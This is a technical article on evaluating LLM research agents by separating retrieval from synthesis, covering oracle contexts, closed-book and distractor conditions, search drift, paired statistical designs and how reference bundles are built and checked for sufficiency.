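# Evaluating retrieval and synthesis separately in LLM research agents: oracle contexts and their pitfalls

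## What a single end-to-end score hides

A research agent is a language model that searches for sources, reads them and writes a cited answer or report. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and xAI all offer one, usually under the name "deep research". Retrieval-augmented generation, an older technique, also gives a model documents to read, but a fixed program looks them up in a ready-made index. *Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), distinguishes research agents by their workflow, in which the agent plans its own searches, keeps track of what it has found and searches again for more.

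Most tests of research agents are end-to-end evaluations, in which the evaluator gives the agent a question and scores only the final text. Someone choosing between two products may need little else, but improving an agent takes more information, because a bad report can come from poor retrieval (finding and selecting sources) or poor synthesis (combining the content of given sources into an answer or report).

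### From question to report

Suppose a user asks how European cities have cut traffic deaths. The agent first plans a list of smaller questions, such as ones about speed limits or street design, and sends a query for each to a search service. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as a ranked list in which each entry has only a title, a web address and a snippet of text. Reading a page is a separate step, so the agent has to choose which results to open. It repeats this searching and reading, then writes the report from what it has collected and adds citations.

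In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), models on average searched more often than they opened pages, and they seemed to take facts directly from the search snippets when they could. A source can therefore appear in the search results without the model reading its full text.

Some systems spread these steps over several models. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes one with an orchestrator that plans the work, readers that extract evidence from documents, an aggregator that merges the extracts, and a model that writes the final report. Each extract has an identifier based on its source's URL, so that citations are preserved as the evidence passes from one model to the next. Below, "writer" means the model that does the synthesis, together with its prompts and workflow, whether or not it also ran the searches.

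Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ADRA-Bank*, a benchmark built from academic papers, describe the research process as three functions. A planner turns the question $Q$ into a plan $T$, a retriever uses both to find a set of evidence $E$, and a reasoner produces the report, $R = \sigma(Q, T, E)$. Each stage's output feeds into the later stages, so early errors carry forward. A poor set of sources may come from a bad plan even if the search itself worked well. Outsiders often cannot check this, because only Gemini, of the five agents that Guo and colleagues tested, exposed its plan.

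### Two agents with the same score

Suppose a good report should contain 100 facts. Evaluators call each fact a checklist item, or nugget, and the share that a report gets right is its coverage. Agent A's searches find 50 of the facts, and its writer includes 80% of those in the report. Agent B's searches find 80, and its writer includes half. Both reports contain 40 facts, so both agents score 40% coverage.

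Both agents score 40%, so their scores don't show that they need different improvements. With a search engine good enough to find 90 of the facts, agent A would score 72%, but agent B would score only 45%. B needs a better writer. With A's writer, it would have scored 64% on the sources it already had.

The multiplication assumes that the two stages are independent, meaning that the writer reports the same share of the retrieved facts whether the search finds 50 or 90. This may not hold, because more sources mean more text in which to overlook something, and the last facts found may be the obscure ones. The writer can also report a fact that it remembers from training but the search never found.

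Multiplying the scores of a system's parts can greatly overestimate its end-to-end score. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) describes DrQA, an early system made up of a Document Retriever and a Document Reader, and reports how each performed alone on SQuAD, a set of questions that people had written about particular Wikipedia paragraphs. For 77.8% of the questions, the answer text appeared somewhere in the retriever's top five articles. When the reader was given the right paragraph, its answer was an exact match 69.5% of the time. If the two rates were independent, the full system would score about 54%, but it scored 27.1%.

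Part of the shortfall arises because the reader has to search whole articles. Given the right article without the paragraph marked, it scored 49.4%, which Chen and colleagues blame on sentences that are on topic but wrong. Multiplying that figure by 77.8% gives 38%, which is still too high. Chen and colleagues attribute a large part of the drop to the questions, which were often ambiguous without the paragraph. The 77.8% can also overstate retrieval, because an article can contain an answer string such as "32" without containing the evidence. In addition, the full system used a slightly simpler reader. The toy arithmetic shows that very different agents can share a score, but it is a bad way to forecast what either would score after an upgrade.

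Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, found a real case like the toy one. They ran the same GPT-5.4 agent on 100 hard questions with each of three commercial search services. It got 25 right with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl. Although the totals were similar, the agent got only 10 questions right with all three services, and 44 right with at least one. The evidence differed too. A second model judged every result the agent saw, and found a page or snippet that supported the correct answer on 33 questions with Brave, 24 with Tavily and 19 with Firecrawl.

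The service with the least visible support thus had the most correct answers, if only by one. For at least seven of Firecrawl's 26 correct answers, the judge found no single result sufficient. The agent may have combined several pages, already known the answer, or guessed. The totals are also rough because there were only 100 questions, and the 95% interval for the difference between Brave and Tavily runs from −9 to +9 questions. Selvam and Ghosh therefore claim only that similar totals can rest on different evidence, not that the services are equally good.

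Other researchers have tried to score the stages separately. *Demystifying Deep Search*, by Song, Liu and colleagues, reports that top models often scored about 72–80% on search but far lower on generating answers. Many agents found enough evidence and still failed to compose an answer from it. The paper also examines whether agents decline to answer when the evidence is missing, which a single pass rate combines with the other two abilities. Strong systems usually guessed instead. *From Intent to Evidence* (2026) weights tasks once by the difficulty of the search and once by the difficulty of the reasoning. Perplexity's research agent led on the first measure and Grok's on the second.

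### The search engine is part of the score

So far, only the agent has varied. In practice, most agents use live search over the open web, which also changes between tests.

Search rankings change quickly. *DR Tulu* (2025) sent the same 100 queries to Google twice, a week apart. On average, the two top-ten lists shared 6.01 results, 2.93 of them at the same rank. Even when the two calls were nearly simultaneous, the lists shared only 7.67 results. Over about two months, *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) measured an overlap of 45% for ordinary Google results and 18% for the links in Google's AI Overviews. That measure divides the number of shared links by the number of distinct links across both sets, so six shared results out of ten would be an overlap of about 43%. The two experiments used different queries, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much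 of the turnover happens within days.

Pages also become unreachable, so two agents that issue the same requests on different days may not get the same text. Yu and colleagues logged every step the model MiroThinker-30B took on several benchmarks. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, websites blocked the agent's access in 392 of 4,666 steps. On GAIA, the agent encountered 39 pages that did not exist.

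Drift can also affect grading. The judge in *EverydayBench* (2026) checks each claim against the current version of the page that the agent cited. When the researchers judged the same outputs again, the mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and to 61.42% after 30. *LongSearchEval* (2026), whose judge also revisits cited pages, warns that they may change, redirect, disappear or become blocked.

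The effect on average scores is less clear. Fresh runs of three agents on *EverydayBench*, 30 days apart and each judged promptly, showed no systematic decline and did not change the ranking. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tested a system that uses search results to judge answers and is designed to keep its error rate under a set limit. When the searches were repeated about three months later, the top three results had an overlap of only 0.47 with the original results on one set of questions and 0.40 on another, but the error rate stayed under the limit. New pages were often about as good as the old ones. These findings are reassuring for averages over many questions, but much less so for a claim that a model beats last month's model by two points.

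Running all the agents close together in time and saving the search responses, as *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) recommends, deals with most of the drift but not with the differences between search services. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) replaced Perplexity's search service with Exa's and kept the rest of the agent fixed. Accuracy fell by 12.0% for Gemma-4-31B-it and rose by 3.0% for K-EXAONE-236B-A23B. The paper concludes that the choice of service is a weak predictor of success. That may hold on average, but a 12% drop is enough to reorder a leaderboard. In *LiveNewsBench*, moving from a common framework to each developer's own search product raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 16% and cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 42%, though the move also changes the prompts and the search budget. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 scored 14.58% with one retriever and 35.42% with another.

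When swapping one retrieval service for another helps one model and hurts another, an evaluator can't correct for the change by subtracting a constant. A gain that looks like a better model may then be what *DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls "better retrieval luck".

### Holding the sources fixed

The remedy is to give every writer the same fixed set of sources in place of search. Someone who knows what a good answer needs chooses this set, which is called the oracle context or reference bundle. Differences in the scores must then come from the writers, apart from chance variation and noise in the grading. Guo and colleagues call this the isolated mode of their benchmark. Their reasoner receives the correct plan along with the correct evidence, and comparing its score with the end-to-end score shows how much performance is lost in the earlier stages.

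A milder step is frozen search, in which the agent still searches, but over a fixed collection of documents. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same search tool over a July 2026 copy of English Wikipedia, to remove drift and keep records that others can audit. Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.94% with this tool and 36.53% with its own web search. This gap doesn't show that web search is worse, because the grading criteria also came from Wikipedia, so the frozen collection was certain to contain the answers, and the workflow around the model was different too.

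The idea of fixing the sources predates research agents and comes from open-domain question answering, the task of answering factual questions from a large body of text without being told where to look. DrQA's separate retriever and reader are one early version of the split. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) then built the split into a benchmark of about 113,000 questions, most of which require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. In one setting, the model received the two gold paragraphs (from which crowd workers had written the question) shuffled with eight distractors, which are passages that are on topic but do not help. In the other, it had to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

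Yang and colleagues' baseline model had an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, of 58.28 with the supplied paragraphs, which included distractors, and 34.36 with full search. Removing the distractors raised the score to 63.58. Giving the model only the sentences that support the answer, which the paper already called an "oracle context input", raised it to 66.98. The model therefore lost about a third of the possible score in reading, even with perfect sources. The loss from search depended on the type of question. On questions that compare two named things, full search lowered the score by only about four points, because both names were in the question. On questions where the model first had to work out an unnamed intermediate link, the score fell from 59.09 to 30.42.

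### Why reports are harder to split than answers

HotpotQA's crowd workers started from two paragraphs and wrote a question to fit them, so the correct sources were known before the question existed, and the correct answer was a few words long. A request for a report on traffic deaths comes with neither known sources nor a short correct answer. Huang and colleagues point out that open-ended questions have many valid reports. Whoever assembles the oracle context therefore has to decide first what a good report contains, and two competent people will decide differently.

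A short answer is scored as right or wrong, while *DRBench Pro* checks each report against roughly 300 separate items. Checking only that every statement in a report has support would not detect what the writer left out. The same report may also miss one item because the search never found it and another because the writer dropped it, so both retrieval and synthesis can fail on a single question.

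Even for a single sentence, it can be hard to tell a retrieval failure from a synthesis failure. Yu and colleagues examined 100 reports from each of two agents and found statements that the retrieved sources didn't support in 25 of one agent's reports and 80 of the other's. They report that agents commonly invent such statements when they have a structure to fill and too little evidence. In those cases, what looks like a writing error began with the search. Giving both agents' writing components complete sources would help show which stage is at fault.

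Retrieval and synthesis are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. In the multi-agent system described earlier, the aggregator removes duplicates, reconciles conflicts and writes a short report on each sub-question before the orchestrator decides whether to search again. The aggregator's synthesis therefore affects later retrieval. A fixed bundle removes this feedback, because a writer that finds a gap can no longer search for the missing information. The evaluator also has to decide whether the aggregator counts as part of retrieval or synthesis, and the score will depend on that choice.

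## Choosing which conditions to compare

A single score from an oracle context doesn't explain why a model succeeded or failed. Suppose a model covers 70% of the checklist items when given a perfect bundle of sources. It may have been able to supply half of those items without the sources, and it may have missed the remaining 30% through errors in either reading the sources or reasoning about them. To distinguish these possibilities, evaluators ask the same model the same questions under several conditions and vary what it gets to read.

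### From no sources to the open web

The conditions range from a closed-book run, in which the model gets the question but no sources, to live search.

| Condition | What the model gets | What the difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The question alone | Baseline: what the model already knows or can work out |
| Key facts | The question and a list of the facts that an answer needs | How much missing knowledge was holding the model back |
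| Relevant documents | The full documents that contain those facts | Finding the facts in running text and recognising that they matter |
| Relevant documents plus distractors | The same documents mixed with unhelpful ones on the same topic | Telling useful sources from useless ones |
| Frozen search | A search tool over a fixed collection | Writing queries, choosing results and deciding when to stop |
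| Live search | A search tool over the open web | Coping with a larger and changing set of sources |

The closed-book run matters because two models can reach the same score while gaining very different amounts from the sources. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with documents. If their closed-book scores are 0.10 and 0.50, the documents raised the first system's score by 0.50 and the second's by only 0.10.

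Giving the model the key facts removes most of the work of reading. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long narratives, includes a control that gives the model these facts as a structured graph. On questions about conflicting sources, the best score was 88.9% with the graph and 27.8% without it, so most of the difficulty lay in locating and reading the evidence. On counterfactual questions, the graph raised the best score only from 23.5% to 41.2%, which suggests that the main difficulty was reasoning. On questions about facts tied to a time, the score was 11.8 points lower with the graph, so supplying the facts doesn't always make the task easier for the model.

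The key-facts condition suits questions with short answers that the model has to derive. It suits reports less well, because the list of facts would be much the same as the grading checklist, and the model could get high coverage by copying the list.

A model can score much lower when it has to search for documents than when it is given them. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question, and it answered 93.49% correctly. When it had to search for them, its score was 79 points lower with one retriever and 58 points lower with another, so the size of the drop depended on the retriever, which isn't part of the model.

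An evaluator can split this step by adding intermediate conditions. In *CoSearch* (2026), the agent writes its own queries, but whenever the retrieved candidates include documents containing the correct answer, a program moves them to the top of the list. The agent sees the reordered list before it writes its next query. This removes ranking errors but doesn't fix bad queries, since the program can't promote a document that the query didn't retrieve.

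*EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse natural hazards and other Earth systems, compared several kinds of hint. Telling the agent which files were relevant raised its score (interval 5.48 to 24.69 points), as did giving it a map of the evidence (2.34 to 21.25 points). For every other hint, including a general plan of analysis, the interval included zero. Knowing where to look therefore helped these agents, but it is still unproven whether a plan helps.

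Moving from frozen to live search should change only the document collection. In their frozen setup, Huang and colleagues fixed the workflow, budget and search tool. A live condition would need the same controls for a difference in results to be evidence about the web.

### DeR², a worked case

In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the four conditions that need no search. Their benchmark, DeR², comes from ByteDance's Seed team and M-A-P, a non-profit research community.

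Eighty-one PhD students wrote the questions, each working in their own field. Each student picked a theoretical paper from 2023 to 2025 and turned its main research question into a problem with a short, checkable answer. One problem is to find the running time of an algorithm that learns a multi-head attention layer, and another is to count the equations in a certain system in algebraic geometry. The student then listed the concepts (definitions, theorems and formulas) needed to solve the problem and wrote out the derivation. A filter removed problems that an older model could solve without the concepts.

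The annotators chose the documents from the source paper's reference list. They included at least one relevant document for each concept and several distractors on the same topic, and checked that no document gave away the answer. Each problem has 6.5 documents on average.

Ying and colleagues tested 14 models, running each twice in every condition and averaging the two scores. The table shows the scores for four of the models and the average for all 14, in percent.

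| Model | Closed-book | Key concepts | Relevant documents | With distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 83.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 80.9 | 68.3 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 78.3 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3 | 72.4 | 52.0 | 40.0 |
| Average of 14 | 55.9 | 75.4 | 62.9 | 51.2 |

All 14 models scored 2.7 to 12.6 points higher with the relevant documents than with none. But with distractors added, all except GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored lower than with no documents.

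Subtracting along a row shows where each model loses points. Gemini 3 Pro loses 12.6 points going from concepts to relevant documents (80.9 − 68.3), and GPT-5.2 loses 12.4 (83.8 − 71.4). Adding distractors lowers Gemini 3 Pro's score by another 14.6 points (68.3 − 53.7) but GPT-5.2's by only 0.3 (71.4 − 71.1). Someone building an agent around Gemini 3 Pro would therefore have good reason to filter the sources before they reach the writer. The same filter would do little for GPT-5.2, at least with so few distractors.

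Ying and colleagues use the term "retrieval loss" for two different subtractions. Where they describe the conditions, it means the concepts score minus the relevant-documents score. In the results table, it means the concepts score minus the score with distractors. Both definitions also appear on the benchmark's project page, *DeR² Sandbox*. Under the first definition, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 lose about the same amount, 12.6 and 12.4 points. Under the second, Gemini 3 Pro loses 27.2 points and GPT-5.2 loses 12.7. Neither definition measures search, because both document conditions supply the documents. "Reading loss" and "distractor loss" would be better names for the two components of the loss.

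The paper also analyzes errors by five of the models. A grader model listed the concepts each model used in its reasoning and matched them against the annotator's list. The models used 69% of the listed concepts on average when the prompt included them, and about 28% in each of the other three conditions.

Oddly, the relevant documents raised the five models' average score from 55.2% to 61.7%, but the models used almost the same share of the required concepts. The documents may help in ways the concept count doesn't capture, or the grader may not be very good at recognising concepts. Either way, it is hard to attribute the gain to the models extracting the listed concepts from the documents.

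A model given the concepts could still fail to use them properly. On the equation-counting problem, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the relevant theorem in its prompt but made up a simpler rule, which gave 4 equations instead of 7.

The grader also labelled the causes of wrong answers. It marked a missing core concept an average of 39 times per model in the closed-book run, 34 with relevant documents, 40 with distractors and 9 with the concepts supplied. The paper describes samples of 50 wrong answers per model and condition, each with at least one label. But labels of all kinds total only about 22 per model in the concepts condition, so that sample must have been smaller. The fall from 39 to 9 therefore overstates how much the mix of errors changed.

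### Why documents can lower a score

Other benchmarks show the same drop below closed-book performance. In *RAGGED* (Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024), Claude Haiku and the Llama models could score lower with retrieved passages than without them, even when those passages included a gold one. On biomedical questions, Claude Haiku and Llama 3 70B could fall below their closed-book scores even when given only gold passages.

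Those models are old, but *MoNaCo* (2025), a set of questions that each draw on many documents, reports a similar result. Gold documents raised the scores of both models tested by 10 points over closed-book. Documents retrieved with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, lowered both models' scores below closed-book, although the prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant documents.

Ying and colleagues explain the drop as a failure to switch between two ways of working. In their account, a model without documents reasons from what it learned in training. When given documents, it abandons that reasoning but fails to build a new argument from the evidence. Their examples of reasoning fit this explanation, but they ran no condition that could separate it from others.

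One of those explanations is that extra text shortens models' reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested models on mathematics and science problems preceded by passages from Shakespeare's plays. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%, and its reasoning shrank by about two-thirds. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at 89.6%, with somewhat shorter reasoning.

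The models mostly noticed that the Shakespeare was irrelevant and moved on, so confusion doesn't seem to be the cause. Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens (word pieces) from finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B and had the model generate them again. With only the problem in the prompt, it ended its reasoning 21% of the time. With 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text in the prompt, it did so 46% of the time, and words such as "wait" and "but", which often introduce a second check, became rarer. DeR²'s distractors are on-topic, so the effect may differ in size there, but a model could lose points by ending its reasoning sooner, without believing anything false that it read.

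### What else changes between conditions

A difference in scores between two conditions measures one ability only if nothing else changed. Ying and colleagues say they kept the input format and evaluation procedure identical across conditions, but the prompts in their appendix differ. In the two document conditions, the model has to open files one at a time with a tool, cite them, and "not guess", while in the closed-book condition it only has to give its reasoning and an answer. A cautious model might therefore withhold an answer in the document conditions that it would have given correctly in the closed-book condition.

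To fit all the models' limits, a program also cut the middle out of any text over 30,000 characters. In one published failure, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that the derivation it was looking for was missing from the truncated text, and used a formula from a later section instead. The paper attributes the wrong answer to the model ignoring a condition in the question, which may be right. But truncation affects the documents and not the lists of concepts, so some of the "reading loss" may come from missing text.

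The judge, another language model, awards marks in steps of a quarter. It is given the list of concepts and awards full marks only to reasoning that uses all the necessary ones, so a correct answer that uses other concepts could lose marks. This favours the condition in which the prompt includes the list.

These problems weaken comparisons between conditions that use different prompts, including the one between closed-book and distractors. They can't explain every result, since GPT-5.2 gained from the full set under the same prompt. The comparison between relevant documents and distractors is sounder because both conditions use the same prompt, and it shows an average drop of 11.7 points.

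Even that comparison changes two things, because distractors make the input longer as well as noisier. *Split the Labor* (2026) had the same problem when testing a model that assessed sources arriving over time. Adding later evidence to the model's input, as an oracle, lowered its score from 0.587 to 0.534. The paper doesn't attribute the drop to a cause, because both the information and the length had changed and the difference might be noise. It proposes a control of equal length in which only the informativeness of the extra text varies. A distractor test could do this by padding the relevant documents with text on an unrelated subject, though the Shakespeare experiment shows that padding isn't neutral either.

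Subtraction also treats a point as worth the same everywhere on the scale. A model that already knows most of the answers has little to gain from documents, however well it reads. Xia's alternative is to express the gain as a share of the gain that gold evidence makes possible:

$$R_c = \frac{S_c - S_{\text{closed}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{closed}}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score in the condition of interest, $S_{\text{closed}}$ is the closed-book score and $S_{\text{oracle}}$ is the score with only the gold evidence. On a set of HotpotQA questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.241 closed-book, 0.767 with the gold evidence and 0.590 with retrieved passages. The retrieved passages produced a gain of 0.349 over the closed-book score, about 66% of the 0.526 gain from the gold evidence.

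The ratio isn't meaningful when gold evidence doesn't help. Xia sorted the HotpotQA questions into 38 groups, and for 9 of them Qwen2.5-14B did no better with the gold evidence than without it. All nine were groups of comparison questions, on which the model's closed-book score was already about 0.70. Leaving such groups out is reasonable, but the ratio then covers only the questions where evidence helped, so papers also need to report the plain scores.

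A model can score higher with retrieved passages than with the gold evidence, so the gold-evidence score is not an upper bound. On Xia's synthetic questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.903 with the gold evidence and 0.975 with retrieved passages. Annotators may mark a passage too narrowly, and a retrieved chunk can include a useful neighbouring sentence.

### The smallest set worth running

Three conditions are enough for most purposes: closed-book, relevant documents only, and the harder condition that the evaluator wants to explain. The harder condition is relevant documents plus distractors when choosing a writer, or the agent's own search results, frozen if possible, when repairing a research agent. The evaluator needs the closed-book run to tell whether the writer used the documents or already knew the answer, and the relevant-documents run to tell whether a low score in the harder condition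 comes from the noise or from a writer that would have failed anyway. The key-facts condition is worth adding if the answers are short and scores are low even with only relevant documents.

Every condition should use the same questions, judge, output format and instructions, except for instructions about the sources. If the prompt with documents includes an instruction not to guess, the closed-book prompt should include it too. The evaluator then compares the conditions question by question, which is called a paired design.

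Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right closed-book and 65 with documents. The documents may have fixed five wrong answers and spoiled none, or fixed 25 and spoiled 20. The gain is five points in both cases, but the evidence for it is very different. If $d_i$ is the change in score on question $i$, $\bar{d}$ is the average change and $n$ is the number of questions, the standard error of the average change is

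$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

This comes to 2.2 points where the documents spoiled no answers and 6.7 points where they spoiled 20. A five-point gain is more than twice the first figure but well within the second. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of analysis for comparing two models, and it works just as well for one model under two conditions. For three or more conditions, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends it with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests all the sets of scores at once.

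Large changes in accuracy on individual questions are common in both directions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. GPT-5.4's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by only 2.1 points overall, but it fell by 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions and rose on others.

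A model's answers vary even when the prompt doesn't, so a single answer per question can't show this. The experiment used 20 answers per question with the made-up words and 20 without. The researchers estimated how much change would appear by chance alone by repeatedly drawing from the answers without the words, then subtracted that estimate to get the 26.2 points.

Pairing and repetition together make a test much more sensitive. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions. With one answer per question and no pairing, the smallest difference between two models that the test can detect is about 11 points. Pairing the questions or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

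The number of runs needed depends on how much the system's scores vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and runs still differed at a sampling temperature of zero, which in theory removes the randomness. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, it takes about nine runs of each system to detect a two-point difference reliably, and about 36 to detect a one-point difference. A writer with a fixed bundle makes fewer decisions than a coding agent, so its scores may vary less, and a few trial runs will show whether they do.

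Repeated runs average out the variation in a model's answers, but they don't make up for having too few questions, because the scores still depend on which questions went into the test. DeR² has two runs per condition and no published uncertainty intervals for its main scores. Gemini 3 Pro's 14.6-point drop when distractors are added is still large enough to take seriously, but Gemini 3 Flash's 1.2-point gain from the same distractors is probably noise.

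## Building the reference bundle

Every condition that includes documents depends on someone having chosen the right ones. In DeR², the students who wrote the questions also chose the papers. For reports, evaluators usually start from an existing work, such as an expert's survey, and collect its sources.

### Starting from an expert survey

A survey paper reviews the research on a topic and cites its sources, so its bibliography can serve as the reference bundle. *DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang et al.) builds its tests this way.

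A language model read a survey's title and abstract and wrote the request that the survey would answer, such as one for an overview of reasoning models. It then wrote the checklist by listing the survey's main topics and writing items for one topic at a time, because models that tried to write the whole list at once often missed items or invented them.

The model also looked for tables and classification schemes in the survey. It turned each one into an extra instruction with its own checklist items. An instruction might be to sort the papers into three named groups, for example. Without that instruction, a writer that grouped the papers in another sensible way would lose marks. The average task has 199.7 checklist items, of which 71.5 come from these tables and schemes.

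Zhang and colleagues built the bundle from data on the references in Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, and filled gaps from a stored index of arXiv preprints. For obscure references, a model read the survey's PDF and a program looked up the titles on arXiv.

Computer scientists named 60 representative surveys, and an automated search expanded the list to 322 candidates. Six experts then screened and edited the resulting tasks, keeping 129 after the first round and 96 after the second. Some of the rejected tasks had instructions so detailed that a writer could work out the checklist items from them. Others had items taken from tables where a tick or a cross made no sense without the rest of the table.

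Both faults concern the request and the checklist. Zhang and colleagues don't say that the reviewers traced the checklist items to the cited papers, so the human review doesn't show that the bundle is complete.

### Letting a model find the evidence and people check it

BrowseComp's questions come with answers but no sources. To build *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen and colleagues gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3 model, which searched the web for pages supporting each clue in the question. The final benchmark leaves out about a third of the original questions.

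| Stage | Questions left | Reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | 1,266 | |
| o3 proposes pages | 1,142 | o3 gave no usable evidence |
| A program downloads the pages | 1,005 | At least one page didn't exist or failed to download |
| People check the evidence | 830 | The evidence was incomplete, or the question was unsuitable |

In the last stage, annotators marked the exact text that supported each clue, then judged whether the clues together were enough to answer the question. If they needed more evidence, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. They also marked the gold documents, which contain the answer. For example, if the question is how many papers someone has published and the answer is 7, a page listing the seven papers counts as gold even if the number 7 never appears on it. The final questions have an average of 6.1 evidence documents each,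 including 2.9 gold ones.

Some questions failed for reasons that more searching could not fix. Forty-two needed distances from Google Maps, and 13 had ambiguous answers. In another, a book's author was confused with an actor of the same name.

The work took 14 university students more than 400 hours, or at least 24 minutes for each of the 1,005 questions. As a check, the group discussed ten examples from each annotator and agreed on over 80% of them. Annotators who had made a mistake had to relabel all their earlier examples.

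Chen and colleagues also had annotators review the few questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong when given the full bundle of evidence documents. The annotators confirmed that the documents supported the right answer in every case. The attainable ceiling, the best score a perfect writer could reach from the bundle alone, should therefore be close to 100%.

The remaining 830 questions are probably easier to document than the original set, because a question was more likely to survive if o3 could find its evidence and the pages were easy to download. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of pages may also favour what o3 finds easily. The method also needs a known answer to work back from, so it doesn't suit tasks that ask for a report.

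### Using the documents behind a summary

Building a bundle from a news dataset takes less work, because some of these datasets already pair a group of articles with a human-written summary of them. *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (Ju, Verberne and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework called CRUX, which treats the summary as the ideal report and the articles as its sources.

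A Llama model with 70 billion parameters used each summary to write an open-ended request and a set of sub-questions that serve as the checklist. The model also split the articles into self-contained passages and rated from 0 to 5 how well each passage answered each sub-question, with 3 or more counting as an answer. Ju and colleagues then removed the sub-questions that no passage answered.

A program ranked the passages by how many sub-questions each one answered. It added them to the bundle in that order until no further sub-question gained an answer, and left out the redundant passages. This produced 150 requests, 50 from the DUC dataset and 100 from Multi-News.

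By construction, these bundles contain the answers to every sub-question on their checklists. But the reports that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote from them covered only 64.6% of the sub-questions on DUC and 61.8% on Multi-News, compared with 26.7% and 21.4% when it had no sources. The human summaries scored 95.3% and 94.1%, so errors in the questions or the grading probably account for about five points of the shortfall. Most of the rest comes from the model, which was small by current standards.

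The 100% figure depends on the Llama model's ratings being right. The filter would also have removed from the checklist any important fact that a summary's writer had added from general knowledge. Ju and colleagues warn that the bundle may lack knowledge that the request calls for, and a filtered checklist can't show such gaps.

### Whether a bundle is sufficient

A bundle can contain only relevant documents and still not contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang et al., 2024) defines a context as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

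Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, matched human labels of context sufficiency in 93% of 115 test cases. Joren and colleagues then used it to rate existing benchmarks, including Musique, where each question combines two to four simpler ones and comes with 20 fixed snippets of text. The model rated the context insufficient for 55.4% of Musique questions.

That figure may be too high. The Musique questions came from a subset labelled answerable, and the 115 test cases came from other datasets, so the rater may have failed to follow some of Musique's longer chains of reasoning. Still, the figure is a good reason to check a bundle even when a benchmark supplies it.

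A good score from a strong model isn't enough to show that the bundle is sufficient. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the rater judged the context insufficient. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess, and for others the model already knew the answer or the missing part of it. GPT-4.1's score on *BrowseComp-Plus* is better evidence that the documents were sufficient, because the model answered under 4% of those questions correctly without them.

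The definition of sufficiency needs two changes before it can work for reports. It accepts support for any plausible answer, even a wrong one, but a checklist item requires support for a particular fact. It also gives a single yes-or-no verdict, which is too coarse for a request with 200 checklist items, because a bundle that supports 190 items and one that supports 120 could both get a "no". *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) applied Joren and colleagues' instructions with newer models and found that 26–57% of the pairs it compared got the same label, depending on the dataset.

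*SURE-RAG* (2026) splits an answer into separate claims, which is closer to what a report needs. For long texts, it treats sufficiency of evidence as a matter of checking each claim, whether the claims cover the subject, and whether they contradict each other. Its main experiments cover only short answers, so it is still unclear how well this works for reports.

Some facts follow from several passages together but don't appear in any one of them. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) counts evidence as sufficient if the answer follows from the stated facts through a chain of if-then rules. Its method keeps only the facts needed for that chain. Answers from this smaller set were correct 80.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the whole pool. Cutting a bundle down to the essential passages, as CRUX does, may therefore make synthesis considerably easier.

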